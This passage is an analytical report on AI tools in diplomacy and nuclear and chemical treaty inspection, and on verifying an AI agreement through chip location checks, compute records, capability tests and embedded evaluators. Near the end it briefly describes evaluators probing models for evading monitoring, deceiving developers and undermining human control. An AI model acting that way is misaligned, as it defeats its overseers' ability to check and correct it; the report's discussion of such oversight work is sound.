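The lab mainly uses open-source models. That could make a shared tool easier to accept, because two governments can each run the same model on their own computers without showing each other their questions. But Leuner worried that many leading open models come from China, and a rival of China might not trust one in sensitive talks.

At the US State Department, much of the initiative has come from individual diplomats. In *Leading from the Edge*, Kruchoski (2026) describes a six-hour contest in autumn 2025 in which ten teams built training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Other staff were using AI for research, translation and preparing for meetings. One officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft recommendations, and finished several days' work in an afternoon. Kruchoski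 knows the department well after 16 years there, but he now works for a consultancy that helps organisations adopt new technology, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

The negotiation chatbots were ready to deploy by the end of the day, but that does not mean they were put into use. Some officers do use AI to prepare for meetings, but this seems to depend on their individual habits. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) urged the department to build a secure system for all its staff, with negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards, which suggests that it did not yet have one.

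Researchers on the MOVE 37 project at Harvard's Belfer Center are planning AI tools for research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves, including live translation and dashboards that track each party's position. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), which covers the project's summit session, reports three technical problems named by one of the researchers, Charlie Posniak: parties change their strategies as talks proceed, they misrepresent their positions on purpose, and success is hard to define when many parties want different things. He also doubts that anyone could hold an opaque language model to account for its advice in high-stakes talks.

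The speakers differed over what the tools were for. J. Michael McQuade, who runs the Belfer programme behind the project, said that AI would provide competitive leverage. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, said that designers should not build the tools to beat the other negotiator. Negotiators could use much of the same software for either purpose. For example, a dashboard of each country's position can help a delegation find a compromise or identify the weakest member of an opposing coalition.

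### Peace processes and climate talks

Ramos had helped negotiate UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI among 193 countries, a process that attracted 55,000 comments. She thought AI could have helped to map the countries' positions, which is a large part of the work in a negotiation of that size.

UN mediators have used AI to find out what ordinary people want from a peace process. In 2020 they consulted more than 500 Yemenis online, and they later held a series of digital dialogues with Libyans, the first with about 1,000 participants. People typed answers to the mediators' questions, and software from the American company Remesh grouped similar answers and estimated how many participants agreed with each.

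The consultations were private preparation by a neutral party, which is more promising for coordination than preparation by a rival because a mediator's job is to get an agreement. However, the warring sides did not have to accept the results. The consultations would count as a shared tool only if both sides had treated the findings as a fair account of public opinion and used them to settle a disagreement. The UN repeated the exercise in Libya, but it was still an occasional event called by a mediator.

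Climate talks involve nearly 200 parties and hundreds of documents, more than a small delegation can follow. At the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, developers offered a tool called NegotiateCOP to help small delegations digest the official papers. It could make the talks fairer by narrowing the gap between large and small delegations, but it too is a tool for private preparation.

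| Case | Furthest step with some evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev | Preparation, perhaps drafting | One official's description of his methods |
| Iran's first ten-point plan | Drafting, if the allegation is true | Rejected proposal |
| German Foreign Office | Preparation | Tools built and used in-house |
| US State Department | Preparation | Individual practice and new training tools |
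| MOVE 37 | None in real talks | Research project |
| UN consultations in Yemen and Libya | Preparation by a mediator | Occasional use in real peace processes |
| NegotiateCOP | Preparation | Offered to delegations |

### Surveys and government forecasts

A survey could show how common private use is. At the MOVE 37 session, Robyn Scott, who runs the government training company Apolitical, presented a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90 per cent saw great potential for AI in the public sector, but only 26 per cent said they understood their country's ethical frameworks for AI. Scott also said that many government pilot projects lacked systematic evaluation.

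The people surveyed were public servants in general, and diplomats handle more secrets than most. Being optimistic about AI is also different from using it. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because the margin of error on the 26 per cent would be only about one percentage point if the sample were random. A more useful survey would ask diplomats which of the five steps they had reached in their latest negotiation and whether the other side knew.

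Even that survey would probably miss the most important cases. With 200 randomly chosen diplomats, it could estimate the share who follow a common practice to within about seven percentage points. But if only 1 per cent of diplomats had ever used an AI tool jointly with a rival, the sample would include two of them on average, and might well include none. Researchers would be more likely to find rare uses in the records of particular negotiations.

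Governments commission AI-assisted forecasts, at least of conflict. The German Foreign Office's crisis early-warning team, PREVIEW, uses data and statistical models to identify places where violence may break out. Nandita Balakrishnan of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, told the MOVE 37 session about projects that use AI to predict geopolitical events for military and diplomatic purposes. Slunkin also says that AI now detects early signs of conflict for diplomats.

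It is harder to show that such a forecast has changed a decision. A warning that fighting is likely in a region can help a ministry decide where to send its staff, but it does not help a negotiator predict how a rival would respond to an offer. AI's skill at predicting such responses is largely unmeasured, as the evidence on forecasting accuracy showed. The best evidence would be a record showing that officials requested a forecast before a particular decision, along with what they had intended to do and what they did after reading it. Neither Balakrishnan's reported remarks nor Slunkin's summary gives that much detail.

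### Why adoption is hard to measure

Diplomats keep their preparation secret, and a rival who knew what they had asked an AI system could infer what worried them. Changes in openness can therefore look like changes in use. Suppose 40 of 100 delegations use AI one year and a quarter of them admit it, so outsiders count 10. The next year 60 use it, but after an embarrassing leak only a tenth admit it, so the outsiders' count falls to 6 even though use has risen by half.

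Boasts and accusations also distort the count. An official promoting a national AI industry has a reason to describe ordinary software as a diplomatic breakthrough. A government that wants to dismiss a proposal without discussing its contents can call it machine-written, which is hard to disprove. Vance's remark would have been useful to the White House whether or not it was true. If such ridicule becomes common, negotiators will have another reason to hide their use of AI.

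The hardest thing to observe is what would have happened without AI. If delegations use AI mainly in their most complicated talks, those talks may fail more often than others even if the advice is good. If rich countries use the best tools, they may get better terms because of their wealth but attribute them to the software.

Delegations could record their positions before and after consulting an AI system, seal the records, and release them some years later. The records would show whether and how the advice changed their positions, but not whether the changes helped. Training exercises could test whether the advice helps, because instructors can give AI tools to some teams at random and compare the results. The State Department's new chatbots would suit such a trial, although diplomats have much less to lose in an exercise than in real talks.

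### Signals that outsiders can check

Negotiators' use of AI is mostly hidden, so outsiders need indirect public evidence of it. One early sign is a *procurement notice*, in which a government announces what it wants to buy. But these notices would miss much of the activity described above, because the German lab builds its own tools on open-source models and American diplomats mostly use software they already have. Ministries are also likely to buy AI whether or not it is helping rivals agree.

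Published rules on AI use are another possible sign. Most would cover things like whether staff may enter confidential positions into a chatbot, which would be weak evidence of coordination. A rule about when a delegation may consult an AI system together with its opponents would be more informative. But rules are easy to write, and Scott's survey suggests that officials may not understand the ones they have.

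A joint statement that names a tool is much more informative, especially if it specifies the version, who ran it and which disagreement it helped to settle. But such a statement usually comes at the end of the talks. Negotiators could provide the same evidence earlier by agreeing, before the talks, on rules of procedure that name a shared tool and set out how to handle a disputed answer.

One sign can be far more informative than another. This example again starts from an invented 30 per cent chance that coordination is ahead of danger. If a large foreign ministry is 90 per cent likely to publish a notice for negotiation software in the next two years when coordination is ahead, and 80 per cent likely when it is behind, seeing the notice raises the estimate only to 33 per cent. If two rivals are 20 per cent likely to agree to name a shared tool in their procedures when coordination is ahead,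 and 5 per cent likely when it is behind, seeing them agree raises the estimate from 30 to 63 per cent.

The table applies the five tests for a signpost to all four substitutes.

| Test | Procurement notice | Published rules of use | Procedures naming a shared tool | Joint statement naming a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears early | Yes, before the ministry can use the software | Often, though rules can trail behind practice | Yes, before the talks begin | No, usually at the end of the talks |
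| Much likelier if coordination is ahead | No | Only if they cover joint use | Yes | Yes |
| Visible to outsiders | Partly, as in-house and secret projects leave no notice | Yes | Only if the parties publish them | Yes |
| Hard to game | Partly, as ministries can relabel ordinary software | No | Mostly, since each side takes a risk by relying on the tool | Partly, as governments can stage one for praise |
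| A decision depends on it | Hardly any | Whether to train diplomats in joint use | Whether to fund neutral hosts for shared tools | Whether other negotiators should try the tool |

The talks over Ukraine may soon offer a chance to see whether negotiators use AI advice. In late November, 24 Канал reported preparations for a meeting of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, possibly before Christmas. If the delegations agreed to check the Russian, Ukrainian and English texts with the same AI system, that would be better evidence of coordination than another interview about how one delegation prepares.

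## Do treaty inspectorates use AI tools in routine work?

A *monitoring body* is an organisation with a mandate to check compliance, such as a treaty inspectorate or an appointed outside auditor. Treaty inspectorates are easier to study than negotiators because they publish their priorities, research and workshop reports. The inspectorate for nuclear materials uses AI for a few narrow jobs. The one for nuclear tests has spent more than a decade introducing one program, and the one for chemical weapons still enters countries' declarations by hand.

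### Cameras, tremors and paperwork

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA has said that its core group of regularly deployed inspectors numbers about 275.

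Much of the IAEA's work on AI concerns surveillance video. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors need to confirm that each cask of it went from the cooling pond to the declared store. Older software flags any movement, whether or not it involves a cask. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks that IAEA staff trained to recognise cask movements at one type of power station. The IAEA's review software flags these movements and can start filling in the inspector's report. In tests, the networks were far more accurate than motion detection. By January 2025, AI was saving effort in reviewing footage and picking out relevant public information, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025).

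The best figure for time saved comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new tool cut the number of events needing close review from 700 to 11 over six months. If each event took five minutes to check (an invented figure), review time would fall from 58 hours to about one. The centre, which built the tool, says the tool still catches everything that matters. Euratom was rolling it out across the EU in May 2026.

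IAEA staff worked on the same tool. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool needs a separate model for each camera and area of interest because nuclear sites look so different. A general image model does most of the visual processing. Inspectors then label some examples from their own camera to train a small classifier that detects whether something relevant is happening.

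The IAEA also has an in-house chatbot that translates, transcribes and summarises documents. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes other tools that were still in development at the time. One looks for changes between satellite images, and another compares particles from environmental samples with a worldwide database.

The treaty banning all nuclear tests is not yet in force, but the preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs a global network of sensors. Large explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground at many stations, so computers work out which signals came from the same event, and analysts correct the resulting list. A program called NET-VISA matches the signals by finding the set of events that would best explain what all the stations recorded. NDTV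 reports that it can miss 60 per cent fewer events than the older program.

Analysts were using NET-VISA to improve their lists by about 2020. But the CTBTO was still working towards full operational use in June 2023, according to the title of Miljanovic Tamarit's (2023) talk, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. Scientists are also training models to analyse gamma rays, which can reveal radioactive material from a test. According to *Confidence building methods for implementation of machine learning tools*, these models still need a carefully developed validation method.

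The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the furthest behind. About 90 countries send it declarations of their chemical activities, in six languages and ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to enter the data manually. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by an OPCW expert group, recommends an AI system to digitise the declarations, extract the data and make them searchable, starting with a small pilot. Staff could then more easily spot when one country's declared exports of a chemical do not match another's declared imports. The OPCW also ran a research challenge in 2025, in which one team worked on identifying chemical signatures.

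| Body | Tool's task | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Flag relevant surveillance footage | In use to some extent by January 2025 |
| IAEA | Sort public information | In use to some extent by January 2025 |
| IAEA | Translate and summarise documents | In use |
| IAEA | Read countries' reports | In development |
| IAEA | Compare satellite images and particles | In development in 2024 |
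| CTBTO | Group signals into events | Used by analysts, but not yet fully operational in June 2023 |
| CTBTO | Analyse gamma rays | Research |
| OPCW | Process declarations | Recommended in March 2026 |
| OPCW | Identify chemicals | Research challenge in 2025 |

Treaty inspectorates therefore use a few of these tools, all of which help staff search or sort. None is used to decide whether a country has broken a treaty.

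### From a conference poster to an analyst's desk

NET-VISA has an unusually well-documented history.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Researchers present the idea on a conference poster |
| 2012–2013 | Developers build and test an early version for seismic signals |
| 2013–2014 | Analysts try it, with positive results |
| 2014–2017 | Developers add underwater sound, then very low-pitched sound in the air |
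| 2015–2017 | The CTBTO tests it on a year of data, away from live operations |
| 2016–2017 | Developers build an interface for analysts |
| 2017–2019 | Developers improve how it handles regional differences in wave speed |
| By about 2020 | Analysts use it to improve their lists of events |
| June 2023 | The CTBTO is still working towards full operational use |

The method became one of the analysts' regular tools about six or seven years after their first good results with it, and about eleven years after the poster.

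NET-VISA was also easier to adopt than many inspection tools. It works on data that the CTBTO already receives, so no country had to admit a new device to a sensitive site. Experts from signatory countries took part in the testing, which gave those countries a chance to find faults before relying on the results.

Security is a bigger obstacle for tools that handle confidential data. The IAEA's safeguards department and the OPCW keep such data on *air-gapped* computers, which have no connection to outside networks, so inspectors can't send footage to a commercial AI model over the internet. Someone has to install the model inside the secure system, test it there and control who can use it. The OPCW's experts also want member countries to know how the organisation uses AI and who checks the results.

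The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions, so even a method that works well can have to wait for a donor. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities that need outside support, including advanced analysis tools, AI among them, and teaching staff about AI and other information technology.

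Other tools give some idea of whether NET-VISA's delay was typical. The CTBTO began receiving data on very low-pitched sound in 2001 and had an operational system for processing them in 2010, according to *The International Data Centre infrasound processing system, a 25 years travel*. IAEA staff were writing about deep learning for surveillance video in 2021, five years before Euratom rolled out its tool. The IAEA's chatbot was in place sooner, within about three years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, probably because a poorly written summary does less harm than failing to spot a cask in surveillance video.

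**Turning a working method into a fielded tool probably takes five to ten years** when the tool affects what inspectors examine, and about three years for office software. This estimate rests on only four cases, all of which reached users, so it leaves out any methods that inspectorates tried and abandoned. Future delays may be shorter because AI can now do much of the programming, but it can do less to speed up donors' decisions or shorten the months that inspectors need to see how a tool performs on their own footage.

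### Evidence that inspectors can defend

A government accused of cheating will look for a flaw in the evidence. If an inspector reports that an AI model gave a site a 93 per cent chance of hiding a violation, the government can reply that nobody knows how the model got that number. It would find it much harder to dismiss a photograph of an undeclared cask leaving the site.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has denied that the agency blindly follows the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal. He said AI helps filter and order information, while inspectors draw the conclusions. The IAEA also holds that AI cannot recommend conclusions about whether a country is complying. Its workshop report warns that large language models sometimes invent plausible answers and that people cannot always explain how an AI system reached a decision.

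For similar reasons, the OPCW's experts want a record of who digitised each declaration, who checked it and who approved the extracted data. They also want to preserve every declaration exactly as submitted, including its mistakes. Suppose a country declares 100 tonnes of a chemical and the software "corrects" this to 10. If inspectors later accuse the country of hiding 90 tonnes, the country can use its original declaration to show that the inspectorate made the error.

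A tool that only points inspectors towards footage avoids much of this problem, because the footage is the evidence. It is harder to know what the tool failed to flag. In Euratom's example, inspectors no longer look closely at 689 of the 700 events. If they checked a random sample of 300 discarded events from many cameras and found nothing relevant, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of such events were relevant.

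A tool that does well on past footage may still miss a real violation. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches* (2023) explains that developers usually test a model on examples randomly withheld from their existing data. But those data contain mostly honest activity, and a cheater would try to do something the model had not seen. Inspectors could partly address this by staging diversions at a cooperative site and checking whether the tool detects them.

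### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. **The numbers in this example are invented.** An inspectorate screens 10,000 declarations a year, and 10 of them hide a violation. Its AI tool flags 90 per cent of the violations and 2 per cent of the honest declarations. That makes 9 real violations and about 200 false alarms:

P(violation | flag) = 9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

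If inspectors spent 30 working days on each false alarm, they would use 6,000 days a year. That is the full-time work of 30 people, or about 11 per cent of the IAEA's 275 regularly deployed inspectors. Repeated unfounded suspicion also gives a country a better excuse for refusing visits. Staff who see 22 false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously, as happened with the repeated warnings before the German attack of May 1940.

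| Change to the tool | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| It catches every violation | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| It flags 0.1% of honest declarations | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| It flags 0.1%, but catches only 60% of violations | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of the flags far more than catching the remaining violations does. But developers often reduce false alarms by making the tool flag only the most suspicious cases, so it misses more violations, as in the last row. A country considering cheating would then face a 60 per cent chance of detection instead of 90 per cent. The IAEA aims to deter countries through the risk of early detection, so it cannot simply choose the setting that wastes the least time.

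A quick human check can reduce the number of false alarms that inspectors have to investigate. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each of the original 209 flags, correctly dismisses 190 of the 200 false alarms, and wrongly dismisses one real violation. The check takes about 26 working days and leaves inspectors with 18 cases, 8 of them real. This is a good reason to use AI to sort evidence and people to judge it, and another is that a machine's conclusion is difficult to defend. The check works only if the analyst is willing to disagree with the tool.

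### Better analysis without access

In Iran, inspectors mainly lack access, which better software can do little to fix. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By the end of that month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that inspectors had since returned to the country but not to the bombed sites. In the latest quarter, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

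The IAEA's estimate that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, its most highly enriched material, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

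AI could search satellite images for new digging or for lorries near a tunnel, which would help inspectors decide which sites to ask to visit first. But satellite images can't show how highly enriched the uranium in an underground container is, so inspectors have to measure or sample it.

Wider access can improve detection more than better analysis can. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors can observe a tenth of the relevant activity and detect 80 per cent of the violations within it, or 8 per cent of all violations. Perfect analysis would raise this only to 10 per cent. With the original analysis and access to half of the activity, they would detect 40 per cent.

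Iran's objections are mostly about security. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring means blaming the victim of the attacks. Iran has also complained about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme. An AI inspector that both sides trusted to reveal only agreed facts might reduce the fear of leaks, but it would not remove the fear of more bombing. The war that began in February 2026 brought new strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, but the dispute is not about how well the IAEA analyses its data.

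AI helps more where data already arrive faster than people can examine them. Tremors from a nuclear test cross borders, so NET-VISA can make a hidden test easier to detect even if the country responsible refuses all cooperation. Countries have already accepted the IAEA's cameras at many sites, and better software lets the same inspectors review more of the footage.

### A signpost for fielded tools

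Inspectorates already use some AI, so a signpost that asked only for "AI in use" would tell us almost nothing new. A more demanding version would be:

This indicator is met if the IAEA, the CTBTO's preparatory commission or the OPCW states in an official document that it has used a named AI tool as its normal method for a specific verification task in at least ten countries for at least a year.

The tool must also meet three conditions:

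- The body has measured how often the tool misses relevant events and raises false alarms, using data that its developers had not seen.
- Experts from member countries have checked those measurements.
- The body pays to run the tool from its regular budget.

The budget condition matters because rivals such as the United States, Russia and China belong to all three bodies and have a say in their regular budgets. A voluntary contribution from one friendly government would show much less agreement among rivals. Euratom's tool would not count, because EU members already cooperate closely. The IAEA's video tools and NET-VISA come closest, but the public evidence does not yet show that either meets every condition.

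The signpost does poorly on timing because it would probably appear years after the method first worked, though still before rivals trusted similar tools to check a new kind of agreement. A published test by working inspectors would be an earlier but weaker sign.

The signpost is better at distinguishing a world where coordination is ahead from one where it is behind, but still only moderately good at it. Inspectorates have growing workloads and tight budgets in both worlds, so they will want labour-saving software in either. But shared funding and testing are more likely where rivals can still cooperate.

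Outsiders could see the official statement and the budget. They might not see the error rates, since publishing exactly what a tool misses could help cheaters. This is why the signpost requires experts from member countries to check those rates. The signpost would be fairly hard to game, because a year of use in ten countries costs much more than a pilot and a press release.

Whether inspectorates routinely use AI tools is most likely to matter to governments drafting a new agreement, who could adapt a proven tool if one exists but would otherwise have to pay to develop one first. Such an agreement could cover AI developers and their chips, if similar methods work there. The IAEA's development programme, which the agency updates every two years, may offer an early clue. If AI tools move from its list of items that need donors into the regular budget, member countries will have begun to treat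 them as part of ordinary inspection.

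## Could an agreement about AI itself be checked?

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will let its companies train an AI model above a certain size until both have better safeguards. Each would want to know where the other's advanced chips are, what those chips are running, what the resulting models can do, and whether the promised safeguards are in place. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have decades of practice with questions like these, but AI has no similar inspectorate. Engineers have proposed ways to answer each question, and some American companies already use a few of them.

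| What inspectors must establish | Leading method | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Timed signals to each chip, plus visits | Optional software exists, but rivals have not agreed to visits |
| What they are running | Records of all computing work, with spot checks | Detailed proposals |
| What a model can do | Capability tests | Common, but usually with the developer's consent |
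| Whether safeguards are in place | Evaluators who work inside the company | First teams at two American companies |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

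### Where the chips are

The leading location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. If a smuggler moved the chip to a site 3,000 kilometres from the server, the reply would take at least 30 milliseconds.

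The key is the weak point, because a government laboratory that extracted it could put the key in an ordinary computer next to the server and move the chip anywhere. By December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. A treaty would need a version that owners can't switch off, on chips from every major maker, including the rival's own.

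Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. This would need little new technology, but it would need access, which nuclear inspectors have lacked at Iran's bombed sites. Inspectors could visit only the data centres they knew about.

### What the chips are running

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing work, recording details such as the type of work, the user, the model, the kind of chip and the hours used. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, because newer chips do more per hour, and publish the share that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66 per cent normally and 20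 per cent under an agreement to slow down.

A company could cheat by labelling a forbidden experiment as safety monitoring, or by leaving some chips out of the database. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic scheme could not withstand this, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's computing power, a company that declared 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent, which is still far below 66 per cent.

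Spot checks could catch false entries. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an inspector could choose some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the training is divided into 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 60 of them takes only 0.6 per cent of the original computation. But spot checks can't find work that was never entered in the database. The saved copies are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the inspector would have to repeat the work on a computer that both governments trusted not to leak them. Building such a computer may be harder than doing the checks.

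### Why counting computation is getting less reliable

Many proposed rules apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (such as single additions or multiplications), commonly 10²⁶. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts and be hard to hide.

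Better algorithms make a computation threshold less useful every year, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. A treaty that applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

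Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the computation needed for the same ability falls about sixfold each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold, but estimates 16 to 60 times for the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The last column below shows how long each rate would take to reduce a model's required computation from 10²⁷ operations today to 10²⁶.

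| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 months |

MIRI's figures measure how fast developers catch up with an existing ability. This rate is more relevant to a treaty because a hidden project would often be trying to reproduce something others had already done.

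Lowering the threshold helps for a while. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation and thinks that reasonable. At Epoch AI's rate of progress, the tenfold cut offsets only 15 months. After 31 months, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴, which about 290 chips could perform in 100 days, and inspectors would struggle to find every group of that size in a large country.

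LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation. One proposal, Plan A, assumes that publishing new algorithms would be safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If much smaller groups of chips could exploit them, publication would help cheaters.

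### The case for counting it anyway

Defenders of computing checks reply that the most dangerous models may still need enormous amounts of computation. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He thinks new methods have cut this to about a third, so an equally good model would still need about 10²⁶, and a better one would need more. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are compatible with Kaplan's statement, which covers most of the year's Claude models though not necessarily the strongest.

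A second reply is that research on better algorithms itself needs a lot of computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

On this basis, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while METR estimated about 80 per cent. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research computing.

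In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. By this formula, if its research labour stays the same, software progress falls to 58 per cent of its former rate. If the company cheats and uses 26 per cent, progress falls to 66 per cent of its former rate, so a modest amount of cheating would not defeat the agreement.

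Growth in AI labour could offset the cut, though. If AI systems doubled the company's effective research labour, progress would return to 86 per cent of its rate before the cut. If they quadrupled it, progress would be 25 per cent faster than before the cut. An agreement that limited computing but ignored automated research might therefore fail even if nobody cheated.

Small experiments also produce many useful ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations that developers used in two leading models. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight high-end chips.

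Checks on computing can probably delay a rival's largest projects by a year or two, which could help a great deal if the two sides use the time to build better safeguards. Keeping a known ability from a rival for a decade would also require an agreement that limits what models can do and inspectors who test those models.

### What the models can do

Measurements taken early in training are a poor substitute for tests of the finished model. Developers first train a model to predict text, and they measure its prediction errors as *pretraining loss*. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

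Kaplan thinks loss is useful for research but has drawbacks as a limit. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might make their models less safe. Kaplan would rather combine tests of what a model can do with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI it does.

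Capability testing is the most mature of the four methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. These competitors trusted METR with secrets they keep from each other, which is encouraging for states. But they could withdraw at any time, and none was relying on the results to decide whether a rival had broken a promise.

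Testers also need to know that they have the right model. A company could submit a weak version and keep a stronger one for its own staff. A digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's entire file, would show whether the company later used a different version, but it would not expose a second model that the company had never declared.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Safeguards also depend on a company's habits, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

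Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive material but can't veto a report, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

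METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right in its November assessment of the pace of progress, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

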